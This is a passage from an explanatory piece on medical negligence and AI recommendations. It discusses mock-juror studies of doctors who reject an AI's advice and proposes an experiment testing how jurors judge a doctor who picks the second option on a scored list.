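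These results are a better guide to first impressions than to verdicts, because the participants read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together. In England, a judge normally decides medical negligence claims without a jury.

None of these experiments involved a scored list, nor did any of the court cases that Mello and Guha describe. Researchers could test the effect of such a list by describing the same patient, treatment and injury to all mock jurors and changing only what the doctor had seen. Some jurors would learn that the doctor rejected a single recommendation, and others that the doctor chose the second option on a scored list. Varying the gap between the top two scores would show whether jurors see choosing an option scored 0.90 over one scored 0.91 as a close call or as ignoring the best option.
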